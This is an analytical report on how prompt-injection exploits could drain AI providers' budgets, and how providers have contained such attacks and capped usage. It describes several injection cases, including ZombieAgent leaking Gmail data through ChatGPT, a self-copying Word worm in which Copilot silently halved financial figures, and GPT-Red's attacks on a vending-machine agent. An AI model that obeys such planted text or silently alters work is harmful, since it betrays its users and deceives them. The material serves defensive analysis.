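Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once. The insurer Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread incidents. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has the same concern about flaws in popular models. These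 warnings concern all kinds of harm from AI, most of them far more expensive than wasted tokens.

Unlike an insurer, an AI provider can limit its losses after the shock begins. An insurer can't stop a storm, and it usually can't rewrite its policies while one is under way. An AI provider runs the service that produces the losses, counts the tokens as customers use them, and can change its limits within hours. Gomes adds that it can redesign the product, for example by changing agents' default behavior. In the $6 million case, the exploit costs $600,000 a day, or $25,000 an hour. If the provider stopped it after six hours, the loss would be $150,000.

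The provider can react that fast only if it notices the exploit, which depends on how steady its costs normally are. If customers' costs are independent, an extra $180,000 is six standard deviations, so it would stand out. If the correlation between customers' costs is 0.001, the same amount is less than a fifth of a standard deviation and could look like an ordinary busy week. The provider would then need to look at the costs of individual tasks or skills instead of the total.

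Tighter limits also affect customers whose use is normal. In August 2026 OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap on some ChatGPT Plus features, having removed the cap earlier in the summer. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a critical blog post, collected complaints from subscribers who could no longer plan their work around the limits. A provider that tightened limits at every suspicious rise in use would save tokens but annoy many of the light users whose payments make flat prices possible.

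## Have providers already faced sudden rises in use across many customers?

Providers have faced several sudden rises in use since 2025. In the cases below, they blamed very heavy users, longer tasks and faults in their own software, and none blamed an injection that spread from customer to customer.

That is limited evidence, because providers rarely publish what a customer costs them, and some notices about sudden rises give no cause. If an injection sends an agent through fifty needless steps, the billing record looks much like that of an agent with a hard task. A small attack might not stand out even in the provider's own totals.

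A large attack on plans with usage caps would be easier to notice. Subscribers would run out of allowance early and complain in public, as they did about the software faults described below. A provider's silence is therefore better evidence against a large drain on capped plans than against a small one. It is weak evidence about unlimited features, because customers would have no allowance to run out of and so no reason to complain.

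### A few very heavy users

On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for its Pro and Max subscribers. The existing limit reset every five hours, so an agent running day and night could in principle use its full allowance almost 34 times a week. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic said that some people were running Claude around the clock, others were sharing accounts or reselling access, and this was affecting capacity for everyone.

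Willison (2025) quotes another part of the announcement, where Anthropic described a subscriber on a $200 plan who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". If that meant $20,000 at list prices, it equalled the payments of 100 subscribers on that plan. Before the weekly limits, an injection that kept an agent busy day and night could presumably have cost as much, because the five-hour limit applied regardless of why an agent was working.

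This case is weak evidence of how fast a provider can react, though, because Anthropic gave a month's notice before the new limits began on 28 August. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025), Anthropic set one weekly limit for all models together and another for Claude Opus 4 alone. The heavy use also seems to have built up over time, whereas a shared exploit could raise ordinary users' costs in the same week.

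Anthropic also automatically raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% for Pro, Max and Team subscribers from 13 May to 19 July 2026, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). An exploit during those weeks could have used 50% more per subscriber before the weekly limit stopped it. An attack lasting only a few hours couldn't have cost more than before, because the five-hour limit stayed the same.

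### Longer tasks at a fixed price

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a problem with the size of its customers' tasks. It bought much of its AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and its Pro plan included 500 requests a month to their models. A request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two.

Then newer models began to work longer on a single request. Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025) explains that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, although most users' costs had stayed fairly constant. On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of use at the model developers' prices.

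Cursor's own figures show why it made the change. $20 paid for about 225 typical requests to Sonnet 4, or roughly 9 cents each. If a subscriber had spent all 250 requests of the old allowance on tasks that cost ten times as much, they would have cost Cursor about $222. Under a fixed allowance of requests, an injection that added steps to each request would also raise the provider's costs without raising the customer's price.

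Many customers didn't understand the new plan. Cursor had advertised unlimited use, but this applied only to "Auto", a setting in which Cursor picks the model according to available capacity. Some customers got unexpected bills. On 4 July, Cursor apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges since the change on 16 June. It didn't publish the number of people affected or the total amount, but the vast majority of Pro users didn't run out of their included usage.

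Metered billing charges customers for extra use, but the provider can still bear the cost if it refunds them. Cursor presumably still owed the model developers for the tokens behind the charges it refunded. A provider might also refund customers whose agents had been hijacked.

### Cutting off outside agents

By early 2026, many people were running the AI agent OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions. Flat subscription prices hadn't been designed for agents that can work all day without their owners. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering outside agent tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Customers could still use Claude with these tools if they paid for each token.

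The change took effect that weekend. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of people faced higher costs, up to 50 times what they had paid before, which would mean $1,000 a month for someone on a $20 plan. The credit would have covered little of the increase for the heaviest users. These figures come from press reports, not from Anthropic. If they are roughly right, some owners were getting far more use than they paid for without any attack.

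This is the closest of these cases to an emergency stop. Anthropic moved a whole category of agents off its flat plans within a couple of days, without having to work out which tasks were wasteful. A provider could do the same if an exploit were spreading through one product, but every harmless user of that product would also lose flat-plan coverage. OpenClaw's creator called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

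The change also affects who would pay for the attacks described earlier, several of which researchers tested on OpenClaw. If one of those now hit an OpenClaw agent running on Claude, the agent's owner would pay for the extra tokens. The change could also have hidden an attack. If a malicious skill had been wasting OpenClaw agents' tokens that spring, Anthropic's subscription costs would have fallen after the change even if nobody had found the skill.

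### Software faults that drained allowances

Anthropic was also dealing with a bug at the time. In late March 2026, Claude Code users began complaining that their usage allowance was running out too soon. According to gu-log's *Claude Code Usage Explosion* (2026), an Anthropic employee acknowledged the problem on 30 March but couldn't yet explain it.

Anthropic gave its explanation on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the software to delete old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the cached text would have expired and the model would have to process the conversation again, so deleting old reasoning would leave less to process. But a bug made the software delete old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.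 This kept changing the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched, and the model had to reprocess text it should have been able to reuse.

Anthropic believes this is why allowances drained so fast. At its list prices, reading 100,000 tokens of history from the cache costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens. Writing that history to the cache again, to be kept for an hour, costs as much as 200,000 ordinary input tokens, twenty times the cost of reading it. The increase was probably smaller on most turns, since part of the cached text could still match.

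Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for the company's staff to reproduce. Complaints were also hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. If the exploit in the earlier example, which cost the provider $600,000 a day, lasted 15 days, it would cost $9 million in total.

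An exploit might take more or less time to trace than this bug. It would come from outside the provider's code, so engineers couldn't find it by checking their recent changes. But if it spread through one skill, the skill's name would probably appear in the records of every affected task, which would give engineers a good place to start.

There were other possible explanations for the drain. Fortune (2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Two days after the fix, a user posted a complaint titled *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026). In reply, Cherny gave several causes, including people returning to very long sessions after the cache had expired. With a context window of up to a million tokens, that alone can use a lot of the quota. A hostile skill would have been one more possible cause of the same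 complaint.

Subscribers bore much of the cost at first, because they lost usage they had paid for. Anthropic had to process the extra text, but only until each subscriber reached a limit. On 23 April it reset the limits for all subscribers, whether or not the bug had affected them, and so took on more of the cost. It didn't publish how many people the bug affected.

The same post shows what can happen when a provider reduces its agents' token use. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, mainly to shorten long waits, though this also made users' allowances last longer. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. On 16 April it added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short, then removed it four days later when one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. A provider can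 therefore cut token use across all its customers with a single update, but normal customers will get worse answers. The provider might accept that for a few days during an attack.

OpenAI has had similar complaints about Codex. On 6 March 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that an issue was causing usage "to be consumed faster than expected". The incident lasted about six and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Issues with increased Codex usage rate* (2026). In its notice, OpenAI didn't give a cause, say how many users were affected, or specify whether the agents were doing extra work or OpenAI was counting their work wrongly. A counting error would have used up customers' allowances without raising OpenAI's computing costs.

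The complaints in June had a different cause. OpenAI found that its fraud and abuse prevention systems had wrongly limited some accounts, and described the impact as limited. According to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026), OpenAI found this cause about six hours after it began investigating on 26 June, but took three days to close the incident. A provider that tightened its automatic defences during an attack could make the same mistake with far more accounts. Customers with infected agents and customers whose accounts were limited by mistake would then make the same complaint.

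A counting error can also cost the provider money. In November 2026, OpenAI emailed Codex users to say it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol requests, according to *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026). Subscribers now reach their limits sooner for the same price. Before the correction, they could get more use than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI paid for it. The email gave no figures. Customers have little reason to report an error in their favour, so a provider can't rely on complaints to detect rising costs.

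Resets are a poor measure of how often such faults occur. Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker* counted 35 resets of Codex limits, an average of nine days apart, but many celebrated milestones such as 8 million active users. Each reset let subscribers use more at OpenAI's expense, so OpenAI evidently accepts some extra use across its whole customer base quite often. A mild exploit could be hard to spot in the weeks after a reset.

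| Event | Cause given | Customers affected | Time taken | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weekly limits, 2025 | Non-stop use, shared and resold accounts | Under 5% of subscribers | A month's notice | Anthropic, until the limits began |
| Cursor's new prices, 2025 | Longer tasks | Not published | 18 days until refunds were on offer | Customers, then Cursor |
| Outside agents on Claude plans, 2026 | Constant use by agents | Thousands, by one press account | A couple of days from announcement | Anthropic, then the agents' owners |
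| Claude Code caching bug, 2026 | Software fault | Not published | 15 days to fix, 28 to reset limits | Subscribers and Anthropic |
| Codex drain, March 2026 | Not published | Not published | About 6.5 hours | Subscribers, and possibly OpenAI |
| Codex accounts limited, June 2026 | Error in fraud prevention | "Limited" | 3 days | Subscribers |

### The price of computing at short notice

If a rise in use exceeds a provider's spare capacity, the provider may have to rent more machines in a hurry. Anthropic's recent accounts give an idea of what that can cost. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October as a step towards selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results a week later.

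Those results went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which the company described as significantly more expensive than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts.

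This affects the earlier estimate for a provider that runs its own models. In the $6 million case, a provider using 80% of its capacity could do about $830,000 of the extra work on its idle machines. It would have to rent machines for the other $5.2 million of work. If rented machines cost 50% more than usual, a premium assumed for illustration, the rental bill would be about $7.8 million.

Rented machines might also be hard to get. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the market as "intensely competitive". Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers, which also run their own AI products, could put their own needs first. If one exploit hit several providers in the same week, they would all be competing for spare machines, perhaps with some of their own suppliers.

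Anthropic has another possible reserve that a reseller lacks, which is the computing it uses for research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. It also has software that decides which work to run on which chips across its cloud suppliers. If the work of serving customers suddenly rose by 60%, Anthropic could cover the increase with about 15% of its research computing, assuming those machines were suitable and it was willing to delay the research.

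According to the filing, about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, so the flat plans, which leave it exposed when use rises, brought in at most about 20%.

Serving all customers cost about $400 million a month in that period. If a quarter of this went to flat plans, which is a guess, those plans cost $100 million a month to serve. The exploit in the $6 million case raised the provider's monthly cost by 60%, and the same increase here would be $60 million. Anthropic's costs have probably grown since, and usage caps would reduce the loss. A $60 million loss would be serious for the people who run the subscriptions, but it is only about 1% of what the company spent on short-term computing in the third quarter, so it could easily go unnoticed in the total in a quarterly report.

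## How have providers stopped such exploits, and how long did it take?

Companies have taken from eight hours to several months to stop hostile prompts and tampered components. The fastest response was a company withdrawing its own bad software release. In the slowest case, a self-copying injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Microsoft's other office programs, still worked 144 days after a researcher reported it, despite two fixes.

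### Where a provider can step in

An injection does harm only after someone publishes it, an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the agent acts on it with a tool. A provider can intervene at each step. Most of its options run on its own servers, so changes to them reach all customers almost at once. The options differ in how long they take to prepare and how much ordinary work they interrupt.

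If a prompt injection arrives in a skill or a software package, the registry's operator can delete that component within minutes of deciding to. Amazon, Cline and ClawHub all withdrew bad components, but copies that users had already installed stayed on their computers. Withdrawing a component also takes it away from people who relied on it. Hostile emails and documents don't come through a registry, so a provider has to catch them later.

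A provider can scan what agents read and block text that looks like an injection. A rule against one known text could go live within hours, though a reworded version might get past it. A broader rule would also block harmless text, such as a company's own training material on prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), filters don't usually catch the most developed attacks, which resemble con artists' tricks. One such email from 2025, written as a routine message about staff restructuring, worked in half of OpenAI's tests. To catch an email like that, a filter would have to detect the lie, often without any information about the company.

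Retraining the model takes longest, because the developer has to collect attacks, train on them and test the result. The developer can then switch its own products to the new model quickly, but businesses that built on the old model may keep using it for months. Retraining can also make a model refuse legitimate requests or do ordinary work worse.

Providers can also accept that some injections will fool the model, and block the route by which they do damage. OpenAI's Safe Url system checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either asks the user first or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. Some legitimate links will fail as a result. The system protects data much better than it protects a provider's budget, since an agent can run 200 pointless searches without sending anyone confidential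 information. Blocking a transfer could even add a few turns while the agent looks for another way.

A provider can also disable a connector, the link between an assistant and an outside service such as Gmail. This takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to understand the attack, so it is probably the best first response to a fast outbreak. But disabling the Gmail connector, for example, also stops every customer's legitimate Gmail tasks.

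Finally, the agent can ask its user for approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends mandatory approval for actions such as payments, data exports and destructive operations. A provider can add this step to its own product quickly, but an agent working overnight will then have to wait until someone is awake to respond. Some users turn approval off. In July 2026 Manifold Security reported that other browser extensions could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read a user's email. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking". Approval for risky actions would also do little to prevent wasted tokens, because agents rarely need permission to search the web or read a file.

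Companies that build their own agents on someone else's model don't automatically get these protections. The security company NeuralTrust points out that many of the safeguards around GPT-5.6 run on OpenAI's servers, so other companies have to build their own. Fixes to shared software don't reach these companies automatically either. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, and Cross notes that the fault was in the framework, not the model. Microsoft can publish a corrected version, but each company that runs the framework has to install it.

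### ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

OpenAI has had to block the same kind of leak more than once. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hostile email made ChatGPT's research agent leak data from the user's inbox. *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (ThaiCERT, 2025) dates the patch to early August, and OpenAI told Radware about the patch on 3 September.

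Radware reported a successor 23 days later. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had by then restricted what ChatGPT could do with links and had stopped it from using its memory after it had used a connector in the same chat. The new attack got past both restrictions. It could leak data from an inbox when the user next asked for help with Gmail. A hostile file could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep leaking data in later conversations.

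The attack spread by having ChatGPT send addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same hostile text to those people. Because the server did the copying, this wasn't strictly a self-replicating injection. That helps defenders, because a provider that stops the addresses from getting out prevents this kind of spread as well as the theft, and email companies can block the attacker's server.

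Radware sent its report on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd confirmed four days later that it had reproduced the attack. On 28 October, after Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for the fix.

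OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from opening links that came from emails, with some exceptions, according to *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* on the news summary site Particle.news. This was presumably a little less convenient for users, who sometimes want ChatGPT to follow a link in a message. The restriction alone wouldn't stop an agent from copying hostile text into a reply, which OpenAI's models later did in simulated tasks.

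### The document flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's flaw involved true self-replication. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes what can happen when someone gives Copilot a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new one. Copilot may follow the instructions, alter the new document and copy the hidden text into it. When a colleague uses the new document as a source, the same thing can happen again, even if the original file is gone.

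In the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report and didn't mention it, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. The user doesn't have to choose the hostile file, because Copilot can find it when it searches the user's cloud storage for relevant material.

Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported the flaw on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. Microsoft released its first fix on 3 April as part of a redesigned editing feature. On 9 April Måløy reported that the fix blocked the original attack text but not a different one. Microsoft opened a second case and released its second fix, which upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, on 14 July, 96 days after the second report. Måløy reproduced the attack the next day on GPT-5.6, the newest model available, and offered Microsoft two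 more weeks. The attack still worked on 28 July, when Måløy published the findings without the attack text.

Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." It added that it uses safeguards at several points and continuously strengthens them, but it gave no date for a complete fix. Måløy agrees that Microsoft blocked the specific texts in the reports. *AI Worming through Word* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes Måløy explaining that the original report also covered the wider problem, in which a source document can influence Copilot and copy instructions into new documents. Whether Microsoft has fixed that wider problem is a more useful test of containment than whether it has blocked specific texts, because attackers can write new ones.

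TechRadar also quotes Måløy on why the problem is hard to fix: "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." Copilot has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the hostile text may already be influencing that judgement.

The attack might spread slowly. The security company Gridinsoft, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, points out that the research didn't show that opening or sharing a document was enough to trigger the attack. Gridinsoft also found no public evidence in the report of attacks on real organisations. Each step depends on someone using an infected document in another Copilot task, which could take hours or months. But Copilot has 30 million paid seats (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*), and companies keep documents for years. A working fix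 from Microsoft could make the hidden text harmless in all of those documents at once, but the text would still be there and might work again if a later change weakened the defence.

Måløy proposes that Copilot attach a record of sources and edits to each document it generates. This would let a company trace which documents had picked up the injected text, though it wouldn't prevent an infection. For now, Måløy and Microsoft advise customers to be careful with outside documents and to check what Copilot writes before sharing it.

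Microsoft also took months to fix Reprompt, a Copilot flaw that didn't copy itself. The security company Varonis reported it on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its January 2026 security update, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*. Reprompt required the victim to click a link, but EchoLeak, which researchers identified in mid-2025, worked without a click. As Cross describes it, a hostile email could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak confidential data while Copilot worked in the background. An attacker using EchoLeak would have had to email each victim, whereas an infected Word document can produce more infected documents without further effort from the attacker.

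An attacker could probably waste fewer tokens through an assistant that drafts one document at a time than through an agent that works for hours. But Måløy got the copying to work with more than one harmful task, so it doesn't seem to depend on what else the text asks for.

### Training models to resist

A model that ignored every injection would make most of these fixes unnecessary. OpenAI's main effort towards such a model is GPT-Red, the automated attacker that later found the self-replicating injections. OpenAI published *GPT‑Red* (2026) on 15 July, the same day that Måløy got the document attack working on GPT-5.6.

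OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models that learned at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still completed their original task. Requiring them to complete the task prevented them from earning rewards by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions on each main model since GPT-5.3.

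In a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

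The defence also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the hostile text comes from the user. OpenAI reports that this training didn't reduce the model's normal abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

Models still resist indirect injections less well than direct ones. On 3 August OpenAI added results for indirect attacks to its GPT-5.6 system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. According to TechRepublic, the attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones.

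GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% score against indirect injections is less certain. Cross takes it and GPT-6 Luna's 95.80% from the research blog CellCog's analysis of the system card. If those scores are right and the tests are comparable, Sol's failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87% between versions, but Luna's rose from 2.94% to 4.20%, so a newer model may be easier to fool than the one it replaces.

It is hard to say whether other developers do better. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic publishes attack success rates for four types of agent, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 neither separated results by type of agent nor showed how they changed when an attacker kept trying. Each developer also chooses its own attacks, so a lower attack success rate could mean a stronger model or a weaker test. Comparisons are fairer when the same attack is tested on several developers' models, as in *AgentWorm*.

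Providers can also use automated attackers to find exploits, then patch them before criminals use them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this for its browser agent. When this works, the exploit never reaches customers and no containment time is made public, so published cases leave out some of the defenders' best results.

### What a 3% failure rate means for a provider

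Suppose a provider's agents do 10 million tasks a day and one task in 1,000 runs into an injection. If 3% of those injections succeeded, that would be 300 a day. If each success added $5 to the cost of a task, the provider would pay an extra $1,500 a day, which it could easily include in its prices.

The same 3% failure rate could be expensive if one exploit reached everyone in the same week. Suppose an exploit costs the provider with a million flat-rate customers $3 a day for each customer affected. If every customer's agent encountered it once, it would affect 30,000 customers and cost $90,000 a day. If every agent encountered it ten times, with an independent 3% chance of failure each time, it would cost nearly $790,000 a day and affect about 26% of customers, compared with 20% in the $6 million case.

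Those chances wouldn't be independent, though, because all the agents would be reading the same text. As with the reproduction number, the affected share depends on that text's own success rate, so it could be close to zero or far above 26%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average results hide differences between types of attack. NeuralTrust reports that it scored a perfect 1.000 on injections through connectors but only 0.910 on injections through function calls, which developers use to connect a model to their own tools. One technique that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI gives the technique's success rate against Sol only as "below 10%", which could still be far above the overall rate of 0.05%.

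A test score measures how often a model follows hostile instructions once it has read them. A real-world infection rate would also depend on how many agents read those instructions and can pass them on. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in a real product.

The test results may be too pessimistic for everyday browsing, because GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the people who write most of the injections on the open web. Closed commercial models followed those injections only 0.6% of the time. The risk may be higher than the scores indicate when a patient attacker studies one product and reworks the text until it succeeds. The human testers in OpenAI's contest also missed most of the weaknesses in GPT-5.1, so a model that has resisted human testers may still fail against an automated attacker.

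### How long containment took

The published times start from different events. For Cline and Amazon Q, they start when the bad version was released, so they cover the whole period in which new users could get it. For ZombieAgent and the Copilot flaws, they start when a researcher privately reported a weakness. A company has less reason to hurry with a private report than with an attack that is already costing it money, and it may prefer to test a fix carefully. During a visible attack, it could disable a connector on the first day and work on a proper fix afterwards.

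The 81 days for ZombieAgent are therefore probably a poor forecast for an obvious outbreak, though they may be a better guide to an exploit that raises costs too little to cause alarm. But that count starts when the problem was reported, and the time before anyone notices such an exploit could be the longest part.

For the provider in the $6 million case, 81 days would cost $48.6 million if nothing else limited the loss.

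| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | Release of the bad version, 17 February 2026 | Release of a clean version | About 8 hours |
| ClawHub skill with 7,743 downloads | Discovery by a researcher, 2 February 2026 | Removal from the registry | 1 day |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Release of the bad version, 17 July 2025 | Withdrawal, by 23 July | 6 days at most |
| Copilot document flaw, original text | Report to Microsoft, 6 March 2026 | First fix, 3 April | 28 days |
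| ShadowLeak | Report to OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | Patch, early August | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | Report to OpenAI, 26 September 2025 | Patch, 16 December | 81 days |
| Reprompt | Report to Microsoft, 31 August 2025 | Security update, January 2026 | Over 4 months |
| Copilot document flaw, wider problem | Report to Microsoft, 6 March 2026 | Still working on 28 July | More than 144 days |

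## How far can spending limits and pricing bound the loss?

Companies have sometimes taken months to fix a flaw that lets injections through. A spending limit works from the first hour because it only caps tokens, tool calls or money, so nobody has to recognise the attack. But the cap applies equally to heavy legitimate use, so a limit low enough to save much money will also stop some legitimate customers.

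### Where to set a limit

A session cap ends a task after a certain number of tokens or tool calls. It protects best against an agent stuck in a loop, such as the one that used 33.8 million tokens on a programming problem. But each new session gets a new allowance, so an agent that encounters the exploit in ten tasks a day can use up ten allowances. The cap also stops agents before they finish long, legitimate tasks.

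A provider can also limit how often agents call a particular skill or MCP server. This limits the loss from a bad skill update without restricting other tools. But some legitimate tools need many calls, such as one that reads a long document page by page. A per-tool cap also works poorly against a hostile email, which can trigger calls to any tool the agent has.

A customer cap, such as a daily or weekly allowance, applies to a customer's total usage across all sessions and tools. It is the only one of these limits that sets a maximum on what a single customer can cost the provider. Customers whose agents encounter the exploit lose access until the limit resets.

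A cap on the whole service protects the provider's budget by cutting off every customer. The illustrative provider with a million customers normally spends about $333,000 a day, and the exploit in the $6 million case adds $600,000 a day. If the service shut down for the day once spending reached $500,000, it would do so after about 13 hours. All million customers would lose access for the remaining 11 hours, including the 800,000 whose agents never encountered the exploit. A service-wide threshold is therefore more useful for alerting staff than for stopping service.

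Zhou and colleagues found that session caps on tokens and tool calls bounded the worst case but didn't stop the abuse. With most models, the attack still often succeeded under tight limits, and attacked tasks used as much of the remaining allowance as they could. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) considered subscriptions under which the provider pays, and many of their attacked runs on newer models used up the whole execution limit. A provider should therefore budget for an attacked customer to use the full allowance.

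### The same exploit with a cap

In the uncapped example, the exploit raised the cost of serving 20% of customers tenfold for 10 days, from 33 cents a day each to $3.33. If each customer's use stopped at three times its normal daily cost, or $1, the extra cost per affected customer would fall from $3 a day to 67 cents, and the total would fall from $6 million to about $1.33 million. The exploit would then take 75 days to use up a month's margin, instead of 17.

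The cap doesn't change how many customers the exploit reaches. If it reached 60% of them, the capped cost would be $4 million.

This calculation also assumes that all customers normally use the same amount. Suppose 80% cost $4 a month and the other 20% cost $34, which still averages $10. The heavy users normally cost $1.13 a day, so a $1 cap would cut them off on an ordinary day. To give them the same threefold headroom, the provider would have to raise the cap to $3.40. A light user's daily cost could then rise more than 25-fold before reaching the cap.

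The table shows the extra cost over 10 days if the exploit affects 20% of each group.

| Daily cap | Exploit multiplies use by 10 | Exploit uses every allowance in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | No upper limit |
| $3.40 for everyone | $2.83 million | $6.13 million |
| Three times each customer's own normal use | $1.33 million | $1.33 million |

If attacked tasks use all of their allowance, the shared $3.40 cap leaves the provider slightly worse off than the original tenfold attack did without a cap. Most of that cost comes from light users, whose unused allowance makes the plan profitable in normal months.

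Personal caps do far better in the table, but they suit people with regular habits. A light user who does a month's work on four Saturdays costs the provider $1 each Saturday. A cap of 40 cents a day would stop that person less than halfway through that day's work.

A longer period would allow for busy Saturdays but would also increase the loss from an exploit before the cap took effect. With a monthly cap of three times normal use, the average customer could cost up to $30 a month. An exploit that began on the first of the month and raised use tenfold would reach the cap in nine days. It would cost the provider $4 million and leave the affected customers without service for the other three weeks. Anthropic's use of both five-hour and weekly limits is a compromise, since the shorter limit slows a runaway agent and the longer one bounds the total.

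### Stopping a task automatically

Zhang and colleagues built automatic checks that run before each model call. The checks limit the prompt's size and the number of tool calls, react if the prompt suddenly grows, and end the session once its cost passes a set amount, which is 10 cents in the moderate setting. They ended all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed, under strict, moderate and relaxed settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so a live attacker might do better. In 25 live attack sessions, the checks ended 23, and an existing limit on message size had already blocked the other two.

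The growth alarm usually caught the attack first, and it gave false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 normal runs. The fixed limit on tool calls cut off all 60 of the long legitimate workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps. A revised version that also checked for unusual growth in the agent's history cut off none of them, though the 10-cent cost limit still stopped seven.

Stopping a task late can waste most of the money already spent on it, because the unfinished work yields no answer. In a separate test of 24 tasks, 13 finished under the fixed 10-cent limit and 9 were interrupted, each with nine of its ten milestones done. The researchers also tried releasing a few more cents whenever the software confirmed that the agent was making real progress. Under that rule, 22 tasks finished and the limit interrupted none. The rule allowed spending of up to 16 cents, though, so some or all of the improvement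 may have come from the larger budget.

Few tools include this kind of protection. Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found that 17 had at least one of the four safeguards and only one project limited cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python software kit told them that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model. When a provider hosts the agent, that application belongs to the provider.

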